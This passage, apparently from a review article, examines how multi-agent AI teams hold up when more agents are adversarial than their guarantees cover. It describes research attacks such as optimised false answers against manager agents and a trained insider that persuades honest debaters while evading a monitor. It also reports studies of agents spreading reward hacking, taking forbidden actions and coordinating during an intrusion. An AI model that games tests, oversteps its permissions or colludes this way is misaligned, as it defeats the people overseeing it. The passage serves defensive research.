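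A second layer of the defence tracks each agent and removes it if the system flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this rule identified every compromised agent without removing an honest one. But an agent that lies on only half the questions would rarely trigger it.

### Agreement on a number

All the experiments so far test whether a team gives the right answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies a task closer to the original Byzantine problem. Each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the honest agents must all settle on any one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

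Without adversaries, a simple rule would solve this task, such as everyone adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round. The language models often failed to find such a rule. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the instructions did not mention possible malicious agents and in 59.1% when they did, although no malicious agents were present in either case.

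Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents. The adversaries were language models secretly instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number but had to send the same message to everyone, which made them weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

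The stopping rule probably accounts for part of this. With one adversary, stopping the game takes six of nine votes, so two honest agents can hold out without preventing it. With four, it takes eight of twelve, so every honest agent must vote to stop if the adversaries all vote to continue. A fifth adversary would raise the requirement to nine, and the eight honest agents could not stop the game on their own even if they all agreed. Quorum protocols fail abruptly for the same reason.

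Berdoz and colleagues prove no bound, and they tested only one adversarial strategy on models from a single family. Still, their results cast doubt on claims that language models do better than the one-third bound. Teams that negotiate in ordinary language can fall well short of what the best algorithm achieves, and the teams they tested often failed even with no traitors.

### Learning whom to avoid

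In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (November 2026) describe a protocol for a different kind of system, in which agents with different owners look for others that can help them. The protocol keeps signed records of past exchanges, which agents use to rate one another, avoid those with poor ratings and choose whom to ask next.

Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested it on programming tasks, making up to 40% of the agents malicious. These agents behaved normally while others were looking for partners. Once contacted, they returned plausible but false claims, invented intermediate results or subtly corrupted evidence. Their messages contained no suspicious instructions that a safety filter might catch.

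With 40% malicious agents, the task score under the new protocol was 3.5% lower than without an attack. The score fell to zero for a baseline in which agents send requests directly to others they know, and fell by 35% for one in which they send requests to all known agents. An external safety filter reduced these two baseline losses to 50% and 30%.

The share of malicious agents in the network overstates what the successful agents had to withstand. Early in the run, half of their contacts were malicious, but later none were. They then received no false messages, so the number of adversaries in the sense of a certificate, C, fell to zero. Avoiding malicious agents is a sensible defence, but the small loss does not show that an agent can reason correctly while 40% of its messages are false.

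The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The standard runs measured scores on only six tasks, and another language model graded the answers. With 10% malicious agents, the direct-request baseline lost 1.7% of its score without the safety filter and 35.7% with it. The filter may have blocked useful messages, but a loss this much larger with the filter than without it may also mean that scores vary widely between runs.

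Wang, Zhai and colleagues prove a theorem about how closely the protocol approaches the best available trade-offs between usefulness, trust and cost. The theorem does not establish how many malicious agents the protocol can tolerate. The attackers in the test returned false content whenever someone contacted them, which quickly ruins a reputation. An attacker that gave good answers to most requests and lied only on important ones could keep a high rating for much longer.

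## The same number of adversaries with a stronger attacker

A good result with many adversaries may mean that the policy is robust or that the attack is weak. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by keeping the number of adversaries fixed and strengthening the attack. Several studies from 2026 did this, and teams whose performance dropped little under a simple attack often lost most of it under a stronger one.

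### False answers tried out in advance

Wang and colleagues, who proved the similarity guarantee for teams with a manager agent, also designed a stronger attack on such teams. They had a language model write 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and kept only tasks whose solution a second model confirmed. Each team had four groups of ten agents, and the attacker controlled two agents in one group.

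Of the four earlier attacks compared with the new one, three write a false answer once and send it. The fourth optimises its text to steer a language model but does not account for how the manager combines the answers. The new attack tries its false answers on a copy of the manager, scores the outcome and revises the answers over 15 rounds. At the published settings, it tries 116 sets of answers per subtask, which is a small search.

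Under DecentLLMs, an existing rule for combining answers, several language models grade every answer and the manager adopts the one with the best grade. Without an attack, no final answer was wrong. With two malicious agents out of ten, and an attacker who knew the manager's rule and model and could read the honest answers, the earlier attacks made between 8% and 12% of final answers wrong on average, while the new attack made 92% wrong. A developer who had tried only the earlier attacks would have concluded that the rule works well against two malicious agents.

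The new attack was less effective when the attacker knew less.

| Honest answers | Combining rule | Manager's model | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | unknown | 50% |
| unknown | unknown | known | 51% |
| known | unknown | known | 52% |
| unknown | known | known | 87% |
| known | known | known | 92% |

*The optimised attack on DecentLLMs with two malicious agents out of ten. Averages over the five fields, calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues.*

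Knowing the rule helped the attacker by far the most. Reading the honest answers added five points at most, so an operator gains little by hiding them.

The attacker in the first row had some information about the system, because it practised on a rotating choice of six rules, which could include the real one, and on models from the same pool as the real manager's. In a separate test, the attacker practised on only one rule, which was wrong, and its answers still defeated DecentLLMs in 49% to 56% of cases. A wrong guess made little difference when the two rules were similar. Answers optimised against one version of the confidence-weighted vote by Zheng and colleagues succeeded against the other version 94% of the time.

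### Scoring answers by their similarity

Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee for SecMAS, the defence they propose. The manager computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. For each answer, it adds up the similarities to the m − f − 2 most similar other answers, where m is the size of the group and f is the number of malicious agents the designer allows for. It adopts the answer with the highest total. In a group of ten with f = 2, each answer's total is the sum of its six highest similarities to other answers.

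An answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the six most similar of the nine other answers, which leaves out three. If at most two agents are malicious, at least one of those three answers is honest. The six that count are at least as similar as that honest one, so an honest answer scores well whatever the malicious agents send. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the right one, any two honest answers have a similarity of more than 1 − 4ε, and every honest answer scores more than 6(1 − 4ε).

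A malicious answer can still win, but only if it matches that score. At most one of its six nearest answers comes from the other malicious agent, so at least five are honest. Even if the malicious one has a similarity of 1, the similarity to the honest ones must average more than 1 − 4.8ε. The winner is therefore at least that similar to one honest answer, which is itself similar to the right one. Combining the two similarities gives the bound of about 1 − 10.2ε for the winner's similarity to the right answer.

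The theorem assumes that each honest answer falls within ε of the right one with probability above 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread of honest answers. The bound then holds with probability above 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²). For ten agents and 95% confidence, ε must be about 3.3 times σ.

The theorem guarantees a similarity of even 0.5 only if every honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 to the right one. If honest answers fall below about 0.80, the bound drops below −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity, and guarantees nothing. In the experiments, the final answers of unattacked teams had an average similarity of just under 0.8 to the reference solution. The theorem concerns answers to subtasks, which may be closer to their references. If they are no closer, the theorem does not explain why the defence worked.

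An answer can also be similar to the right one and still be wrong. A prescription for 50 milligrams may be more similar to one for 5 milligrams than two correct prescriptions worded differently are to each other.

With SecMAS in place, the optimised attack made at most 2% of final answers wrong in any field, even when the attacker knew the rule and practised on it. But the search for false answers gave higher scores to results further from the truth, so it favoured large errors, which a similarity rule rejects most easily, over small errors that change the conclusion. The tasks also suited the defence, because the honest agents produced no wrong final answers when nobody attacked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed, particularly where honest answers vary in quality.

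They also tested what happens when the designer allows for too few malicious agents. With two malicious agents, SecMAS became vulnerable at f = 1 but not at f = 2, 3 or 4. This is probably because at f = 1 the manager leaves out only two of the other answers when it scores an honest one. If those are the two malicious answers, the other seven honest answers all count toward the score, and one poor answer among them lowers the score of every good one. At f = 2 the manager can leave out the poor answer as well.

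By the same reasoning, three malicious agents should be harmful at f = 2. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the attack rarely succeeded when 30% of the agents were malicious. Their standard setting was f = 2, and they do not say whether they raised it for this test. If they did not, exceeding f by one adversary was nearly harmless here, although it was harmful in the other experiment.

For designers who do not know how many agents are malicious, they recommend f = m/2 − 1, which is four in a group of ten. This setting hardly changed the quality of the answers in their tests, but it weakens the guarantee. At f = 4, a guaranteed similarity of 0.5 requires every honest answer to have a similarity above 0.98 to the right one, compared with 0.95 at f = 2.

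### One trained insider among three honest agents

A single adversary can do great damage if it has learned how the others react. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent into a team with three honest ones. In their main test, the four agents discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds, and then the honest ones give their final answers. The malicious agent always argues for the same wrong option and runs on a smaller language model than the honest agents.

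The insider learned from records of earlier debates. Ju and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the honest agents, then used reinforcement learning to train the insider against that model. During a real debate, the insider drafts several arguments and sends the one that the model predicts will be most persuasive.

| Insider | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Same small model, untrained | 61.0% |
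| Four earlier attacks | 53.5% to 60.1% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 42.8% |
| New insider | 25.4% |

*One insider among four agents, as measured by Ju and colleagues on 400 questions with three repetitions.*

The honest agents outnumbered the insider three to one in every row. The new insider was also harder to spot. A language model monitor that read the transcripts identified it in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack. The same monitor flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider.

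Ju and colleagues then added three existing defences. W-MSR, a filter from control theory, discards the most extreme values an agent receives. Self-Anchored Consensus, the method of Lee and colleagues, has each agent score the answers it receives and discard the lowest. Both filters allowed for exactly one adversary, the number present. The third defence was the confidence-weighted vote, which had already failed the retest with agents that lied about their confidence.

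A second task also tested the defences against the insider. In this task, the honest agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 and must all reach the same position within ten rounds. Without an insider or a defence, they succeeded in 45.8% of games.

| Defence | Debate, no insider | Debate, trained insider | Meeting game, random insider | Meeting game, trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
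| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | 30.4% | 14.0% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% | 29.7% | 13.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 67.9% | 32.3% | not applicable | 13.8% |

*Accuracy in the debate and share of successful meeting games, as measured by Ju and colleagues.*

With the W-MSR filter, the agents met in fewer than a quarter of games against the trained insider. Against the random insider, which picks a new position at random in every round, they met more often than they had with no filter and no insider, so testing against the random insider alone would make W-MSR look like a complete success.

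Four fully connected agents meet the network condition that Self-Anchored Consensus sets for one adversary, but its theorems cover only the scores that agents give. If the adversary's argument is convincing enough to earn a high score, the other agents have no reason to discard it.

The honest agents were unusually easy to persuade. One of the three was told to be extremely suggestible, and the other two were told to balance their own reasoning against the arguments of others. In one debate, one of these two gave up its correct answer and accepted the insider's claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is 12. The damage also depended on the model and the network. In the meeting game, the insider had no effect when the agents ran on Google's Gemma-3-12B, or when the insider could reach only one agent at the end of a chain.

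Ju and colleagues largely stopped the insider by training the honest agents on recorded attacks to keep the answers they would have given without an insider. This raised accuracy under attack to 68.8%. They did not retrain the insider against these agents or against the three filters, so all the figures in the table are upper bounds on worst-case performance. The 68.8% is probably the least certain, because those agents were trained against an earlier version of the same attacker.

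### Choosing the message, the agent and the moment

An attacker can also do more harm by choosing its targets well. Standen and colleagues studied trained policies whose agents send each other messages, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the networks. At any step, the attacker alters some of the messages to a single agent, each by at most a fixed amount. Their method measures how sensitive each agent's decision is to each message and attacks where the sensitivity is greatest. It also tries to push the agent towards actions the agent rates badly, because a different action is not always worse.

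The largest test is a traffic game in which up to 20 cars pass through four junctions and must not collide. The cars share their observations with each other. All the attacks in the table disturbed about half of the steps.

| How the attacker chose the car and the moment | Attacked steps at which the action changed | Collisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Ratio of best to worst action value | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |
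| Highest action value | 100% | 2.83 | −58.0 |
| Gap between best and worst action | 96% | 15.23 | −188.7 |
| Sensitivity to messages | 99% | 18.03 | −218.4 |

*Averages per game, as measured by Standen and colleagues. The last row is the version of their method that aims for the worst action.*

The cars can only stop or go, so every successful attack forces the same kind of mistake, and the harm depended on which car the attacker misled and when. The first attack changed the car's action every time but did almost no harm, presumably because it struck when stopping or going made little difference. The choice of which messages to alter mattered little here, since choosing them at random gave a reward of −227.7 with the same method.

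The new method did the most damage in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate. In those cases, it did 42% more damage on average than the other attacks. But when the attacks disturbed three quarters of the steps in the large traffic game, the method based on the gap between actions did more damage than the new method (−261.1 against −177.6). An evaluator who used any one of these attacks alone would have overestimated the policy's robustness in some of the tests.

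Some attacks improved the team's performance. In a game where three agents look for a landmark, the reward rose from 1.56 without an attack to about 2.0 when the attacker disturbed a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues had assumed that the agents were trained well enough that any change to their actions would make them worse, but they now doubt this. The agents had probably settled into mediocre habits, which the attacker sometimes disrupted. Since an attacker can always leave the messages alone, a reward above the unattacked level proves that the attack was not the strongest possible.

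Agents that had learned their own code of four short messages lost much less reward than agents that shared their observations. However, any two of these messages were at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by only 1, so it could distort a message but not replace it with another. A count-based threat model would allow replacement, so this result is little evidence of how these agents would cope with a sender that transmits false messages.

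An attacker does not need full knowledge of the agents' networks. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker sees only what the agents observe and do. The attacker trains models to imitate the agents and uses them to compute small changes to an agent's observations that will lead it to take a chosen bad action. A separate learned policy picks one agent to attack and one bad action to induce at every step.

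In a StarCraft battle with a team of eight, the trained agents won every game without an attack. They won 32% when an attack always misled the same agent, and 25% when another attack fully controlled one fixed agent's actions. They won none when the attacker could choose a new victim at each step, so choosing the victim did more harm than fully controlling a fixed one. Switching victims also cut the win rate to zero in three other small tasks, where the attacks on a fixed agent left it between 5% and 25%. In the two largest tasks, the teams still won 22% and 28% of games against the attacker who could switch victims, and random disturbances to all the agents at once did slightly more harm.

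Whether this attack has one adversary or many depends on the threat model. It misleads one agent at a time but may reach most of the team over a whole game. The certificate of Sun and colleagues lets the attacker pick different messages at every step, so only the number of adversaries at each step would matter. Under methods that assume the same sensors are faulty throughout, the attack could count as eight adversaries. Neither type of proof directly covers this attack, because it alters observations and not messages.

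Chen and colleagues also attacked teams that had already trained against a varied set of attackers. These teams won between 91% and 98% of games in the four small tasks without an attack, and none under the new attack. Training against one set of attackers had not prepared them for a different kind, which may also be true of the hardened debaters.

### What happened to earlier defences

The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences, none of which had a certificate. Seven worked mainly by making the network's gradients useless to standard attacks. Attacks that got round this defeated six completely and the seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more. Their designers had already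 tested most of these defences with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

Defences for language models have done no better against stronger attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against malicious prompts and hidden instructions. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

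The 2026 experiments with a manager agent included a defence of this kind, a detector that screens the agents' answers before the manager summarises them. With two malicious agents out of ten and an attacker who had no inside knowledge, the best simple attack made 26% of final answers wrong, and the optimised attack made 47% wrong. When Wang and colleagues told the attacker the rule and the honest answers, the figure rose to 82%.

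A policy's guarantee holds against a stronger attacker up to the certified number of adversaries, as long as the proof is correct and the threat model covers that attacker. Above that number, the policy's measured robustness depends on how hard somebody has tried to break it, as it does for defences that have no proof.

### Attackers who know less

In the tests on DecentLLMs, an attacker without inside knowledge did about half as much damage as one that knew everything. It still made 50% of final answers wrong, about five times as many as simple attacks like those in most evaluations did. These results only partly support the common argument that real attackers are weaker because they do not know the networks, cannot practise on a copy and have little time. Sun and colleagues use this argument to explain why their policy did well with three adversaries.

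The reply is most convincing when nobody is trying to do harm. False messages from broken sensors or a noisy radio link are not optimised against the policy, so tests with random or realistic faults are appropriate. Even then, faults with a common cause can all distort the messages in the same direction.

It is also reasonable when the operator can prevent the attacker from practising. The insider in the debates needed about 3,000 recorded debates and nearly as many live ones. The attack on the StarCraft teams needed no access to the networks, but its designers could control the selected agents' actions during training. An intruder who takes over one robot in a private warehouse for an hour would have neither opportunity, though an attacker who can buy the same robot or has been a member of the team for months may have both.

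This kind of protection is usually weaker for teams of language models. Many run on public models and published frameworks, so an attacker can build a similar team and practise on it. Other companies may own some of the agents and see the team's messages in the normal course of their work. The attacks also worked when the real target differed from the practice one. Ju and colleagues' insider was nearly as effective against debaters with reworded instructions, even without further training.

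An operator who relies on the attacker's ignorance should include it in the threat model and test with a strong attacker that has exactly the knowledge the threat model allows. A weak attack can't replace this test, because it may fail for reasons unrelated to what a real attacker would know. The test result also stops applying once the attacker learns the secret. For DecentLLMs with a known model, 51% of answers were wrong while the rule was secret and 87% were wrong once the attacker knew it.

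## Whether the certified number holds in a deployed system

A certificate's guarantee is conditional. In the food game with k = 2, honest messages support each certified move if at most two of the eight messages are false. An operator cannot tell from the proof how often this condition holds, or whether honest support is enough for the system's task.

Sun and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the messages. They argue that attacking each channel takes resources, that somebody would probably notice an attack on the majority, and that hardware failures usually affect only a limited fraction of channels. These reasons are weaker when the senders have something in common. If all eight senders run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them.

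### A shared flaw among eight messages

Suppose an attacker controls each of the eight messages with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability of more than two false messages is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ − 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 3.8%.

Now suppose the attacker also has a 0.05 probability of finding a flaw that would give it all eight messages at once. To keep the overall risk for each message at 0.1, each message's separate risk has to fall to about 0.053, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.1.

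| | Independent | With a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A given message is false | 10% | 10% |
| More than two are false (k = 2 certificate no longer applies) | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| More than three are false (k = 1 certificate no longer applies) | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| All eight are false | one in a hundred million | one in twenty |

*Invented probabilities, for illustration only.*

An operator who assessed each sender separately would find the same 10% risk in both columns. The shared flaw raises the probability of exceeding the certified number only from 3.8% to 5.6%, but it makes the typical failure much worse. With independent senders, 87% of the cases above the certified number involve exactly three false messages, the case Sun and colleagues tested. With the shared flaw, 89% involve all eight, and no way of combining the messages can help. Good results with three adversaries are therefore useful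 when senders fail independently but almost irrelevant when they share a serious flaw.

The usual ways of making the team safer also help much less when the senders share the flaw. Retraining with k = 1 reduces the risk from 3.8% to 0.5% if the senders are independent, but only from 5.6% to 5.0% if they share the flaw. A team of 101 agents with k = 2 has a certified number of 29. The chance of more than 29 false messages is about one in 40 million with independent senders, but still 5% with the shared flaw.

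He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, use a standard formula for this effect when language models vote on changes to computer systems. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. In the example with the shared flaw, ρ is 0.47, so the eight messages are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of extra messages could raise this above 2.1. The formula describes how much an average varies, so it does not replace the calculation in the table. He and Yu also analyse a simple model of debate in which every agent moves towards the group's average in each round. The effective number of voters falls towards one, so agents that discuss a question before voting provide less independent evidence than agents that vote first.

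### How often language models fail together

The 5% in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for deployed teams. But there is good evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

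When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not show which one.

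Using different models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well their responses compress together. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou warn that the number of agents, providers or model families is a poor predictor of whether a team's members will fail together.

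No attacker caused these mistakes, and an attack might behave differently. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material an agent reads. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. The higher figure is partly because the other models were easy to hijack anyway, and all these models are now old. Still, an attacker who can hijack the strongest model in a mixed team may be able to hijack most of the others without further work.

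*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that some common risk can remain even if every agent runs a different model and the agents' faults are independent. This happens when the strength of the agents' responses varies with their environment. The result resembles herding, but the agents have no shared signal to follow.

### Routes that share a provider

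Similar problems arise when messages pass through shared infrastructure. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) protects messages between language-model agents from intermediaries that can read and alter them. The sender transmits each message over several routes, some of which carry only a short digital fingerprint of it. The receiver accepts the message if the fingerprints from more than half of the routes match. This protects against tampering on fewer than half of the routes, but not against a sender that lies.

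With five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues note that this follows directly from the voting rule. The weak point is the assumption that an attacker has to take over the routes one at a time. If all five belong to one provider, whoever controls that provider controls every route. If three providers carry two, two and one of the routes, the message still gets through when an attacker controls any one provider. The limit therefore depends on the largest group of routes that can fail together. Lun and colleagues ran all the routes through one shared system, so they tested the voting rule but not whether the routes were independent.

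*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the information behind each vote. It counts the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three of five approvals and three reviewers read the same outdated data feed, that number is one. The paper proves that adding reviewers without changing the required number of approvals cannot raise it. The count's accuracy depends on the operator's list of possible faults, and a newly discovered dependency can lower the count but never raise it.

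The same method can translate a certified number of messages into a number of faults. Suppose the blue agent's eight senders get their positions from shared map servers. If four servers each supply two senders, the k = 2 certificate covers the failure of any one server. If three servers instead supply three, three and two senders, one failure can produce three false messages, which is more than the certificate covers, even though the policy and its proof are unchanged.

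### Misled agents that mislead others

The number of adversaries can also grow while the system is running, depending on what the messages contain. In the food game, the red agent reports its own position and what its sensors detect. A false message can send it to the wrong place, but its next report is still true. A language-model agent usually passes on conclusions, which may rest on false information from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of a planner, an executor and a critic in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. It adds that agents built on the same model are less able to correct each other because they share blind spots.

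*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

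The cheating rate was 7% among agents that worked alone and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were ordinary models. No code carried an "accepted" label. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

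Only one of the cheating agents had been planted as an adversary. The others were standard models instructed to follow the rule, so an audit before the run would have found one bad agent in 256. If an agent read eight messages from randomly chosen senders, its chance of receiving more than two bad messages would rise from 5% to 45% as the share of bad senders rose from 11% to 30%. A certified number of two might therefore be sufficient at the start of such a run but often exceeded by the end.

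Contact with cheaters does not explain all of this. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat in the first round, but about 21 cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. The results also varied by problem and model. No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the percentages are a poor guide to other teams.

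*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between starting bad behaviour and continuing it. The researchers gave agents 20 tasks with tools that could do real damage inside a test environment. Four model set-ups took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks they inherited half-finished from an agent that had already begun to misbehave. The researchers had a modified model write these histories, and they did not observe misbehaviour spreading along a chain of agents.

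Wu and colleagues also recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. Wu and colleagues say the reports do not establish how the agents found the board. The agents may have persuaded each other, or they may have acted alike because they had the same model or instructions. Either explanation would be equally bad for a certificate that allows for a handful of independent adversaries.

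Warnings can slow the spread. When the planted honest agents in Vaid's networks warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% of ordinary agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that agents pass on through ordinary messages and files, and reports that these ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. Neither result gives an upper limit on the number of misled agents, which is what a certificate would need.

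### A guarantee for one receiver

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may cover less than the operator expects, because the reward certificate for the food game applies to one receiver and assumes the other agents' policies stay fixed. In a deployed team, all nine agents receive messages, and an attacker may interfere with any of them.

If an attacker controls each of the 72 channels between the nine agents independently with probability 0.1, any one agent has a 3.8% chance of receiving more than its limit of two false messages. The chance that at least one agent does is about 29%. If the attacker instead takes over three or more agents and makes them lie to everybody, all the honest agents exceed their limit at the same time.

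The reward guarantee can fail for the blue agent even if no agent receives more than two false messages, because its proof treats the green agent's behaviour as part of the environment. If false messages lead the green agent into an empty corner, it still reports truthfully but no longer passes any blue food. The blue agent's reward could fall below the guaranteed floor, which was derived from games where the green agent wasn't misled. The guarantee for each action still holds, because it depends only on the messages the blue agent receives at that step.

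The same gap appears when an operator updates the other agents' software. The update changes their policies, so any floor the operator estimated with the old policies is out of date.

In tasks that need coordination, such as Hallway, individually certified actions may still combine into a bad joint action. Two robots at a narrow crossing could each have a valid certificate for going first, and collide. A certificate would have to cover both actions together to rule this out.

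### Honest senders that are wrong

Certificates of this kind protect honest information from false information, but they do not guarantee that the honest information is correct. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of several AI reviewers who consider a request to let an account change a live computer system. Every reviewer follows the voting protocol, signs its vote and sends everyone the same answer. The protocol works correctly, but the reviewers approve an unsafe request that breaks a rule keeping two parts of the system apart.

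He and Yu therefore allow for honest reviewers that approve the same invalid request, as well as for malicious reviewers as usual. If at most f reviewers are malicious and at most e honest ones make the same mistake, an invalid request can collect f + e votes, so approval must require more than f + e votes. It is difficult to estimate e, which depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated.

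*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that fewer than a third of the auditing agents are malicious and acknowledges that the honest ones may still make mistakes. A panel of six can therefore include at most one malicious auditor. With one present, a majority vote goes wrong if three of the five honest auditors make the same mistake. The similarity rule that protects a manager agent in SecMAS has the same weakness, because it assumes that honest answers are close to the right one.

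An operator can count honest mistakes as false messages or as true ones. Counting them as false makes the certificate's guarantee more useful, but its condition then fails more often than if they are counted as true. An operator who counts them as true when estimating C, and then assumes that honest messages are correct, overestimates how safe the system is.

### Agreement on a label

Agents can also agree on an answer without agreeing on what it means. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that judge whether evidence supports a claim. A conventional certificate records that enough agents signed the same verdict, so two teams that answer "supported" for incompatible reasons have identical records. An operator who also acts on the reasons has no guarantee about them.

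Xu and colleagues built a protocol that can also certify that agents' explanations are close in meaning. It converts each explanation into a vector and measures the angles between vectors. This did not work well for free-text explanations. The protocol allowed an angle of up to 0.65 radians from a central explanation, but a tenth of honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away. Most of the subtler false explanations fell within the limit. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest explanations, the method detected at most 8% of the false ones. A simpler comparison of the words detected 38% to 80%.

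When Xu and colleagues required a tighter answer format, honest answers varied about twenty times less, while attacks moved the answers as far as before. A filter could then distinguish honest answers from attacked ones. An operator who needs agreement on reasons may therefore gain more from restricting how agents answer than from a more elaborate voting protocol.

Xu and colleagues also found a case in which two malicious agents can decide their protocol's verdict. Suppose five honest agents judge the evidence insufficient and three judge that it supports the claim. If the two malicious agents join the three, the vote is tied, and the published rules resolve the tie in favour of "supported". These five agents can supply the five signatures that the protocol requires, and if their explanations are close enough, the honest minority's verdict receives a full certificate. They fixed this with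 four lines of code that require a verdict to lead by at least one vote.

### False certificates and failed conditions

The tie-break attack used no more malicious agents than the protocol permits, and every theorem about the protocol remained true, but none of the theorems guaranteed that the majority's verdict would win. A false certificate and a certificate whose condition has failed are two other, separate problems.

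Suppose the blue agent hits the obstacle in the middle of the map although its vote check, set for two adversaries, succeeded. If only two messages were false and no pair of honest messages supported the move, the certificate was wrong, and somebody has to find the error in the proof or the code. If three messages were false, there were more than the certificate covers. The proof may be sound, and the operator needs better protection for the senders or a policy with a higher certified number. If two messages were false and an honest pair supported the move, the certificate was correct, but the operator needs a stronger guarantee, such as a separate rule that keeps the agent away from the obstacle.

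The operator cannot tell which of these happened from the blue agent's own log, because it contains the eight messages and the votes but not which messages were false. To find out, the operator has to compare the messages with the senders' sensor records from that time, which an attacker who controlled a sender may also have altered.

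## How to measure and report robustness above the certified number

A test with more adversaries than the certified number is easier to interpret if the experimenters strengthen the attack as they add adversaries and compare the agent's score with what it could earn alone. Most of the methods come from research on image classifiers and also apply to agents like those in the food game.

### What earlier guidance covers

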